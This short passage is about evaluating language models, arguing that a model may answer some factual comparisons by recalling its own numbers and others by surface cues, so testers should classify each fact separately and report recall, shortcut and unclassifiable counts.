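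A model can use both recall and pattern-matching, since the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested followed their own numbers on some comparisons and surface cues on others. A tester should therefore judge each fact separately and report how many answers fit recall, how many fit a shortcut, and how many the tests couldn't classify.
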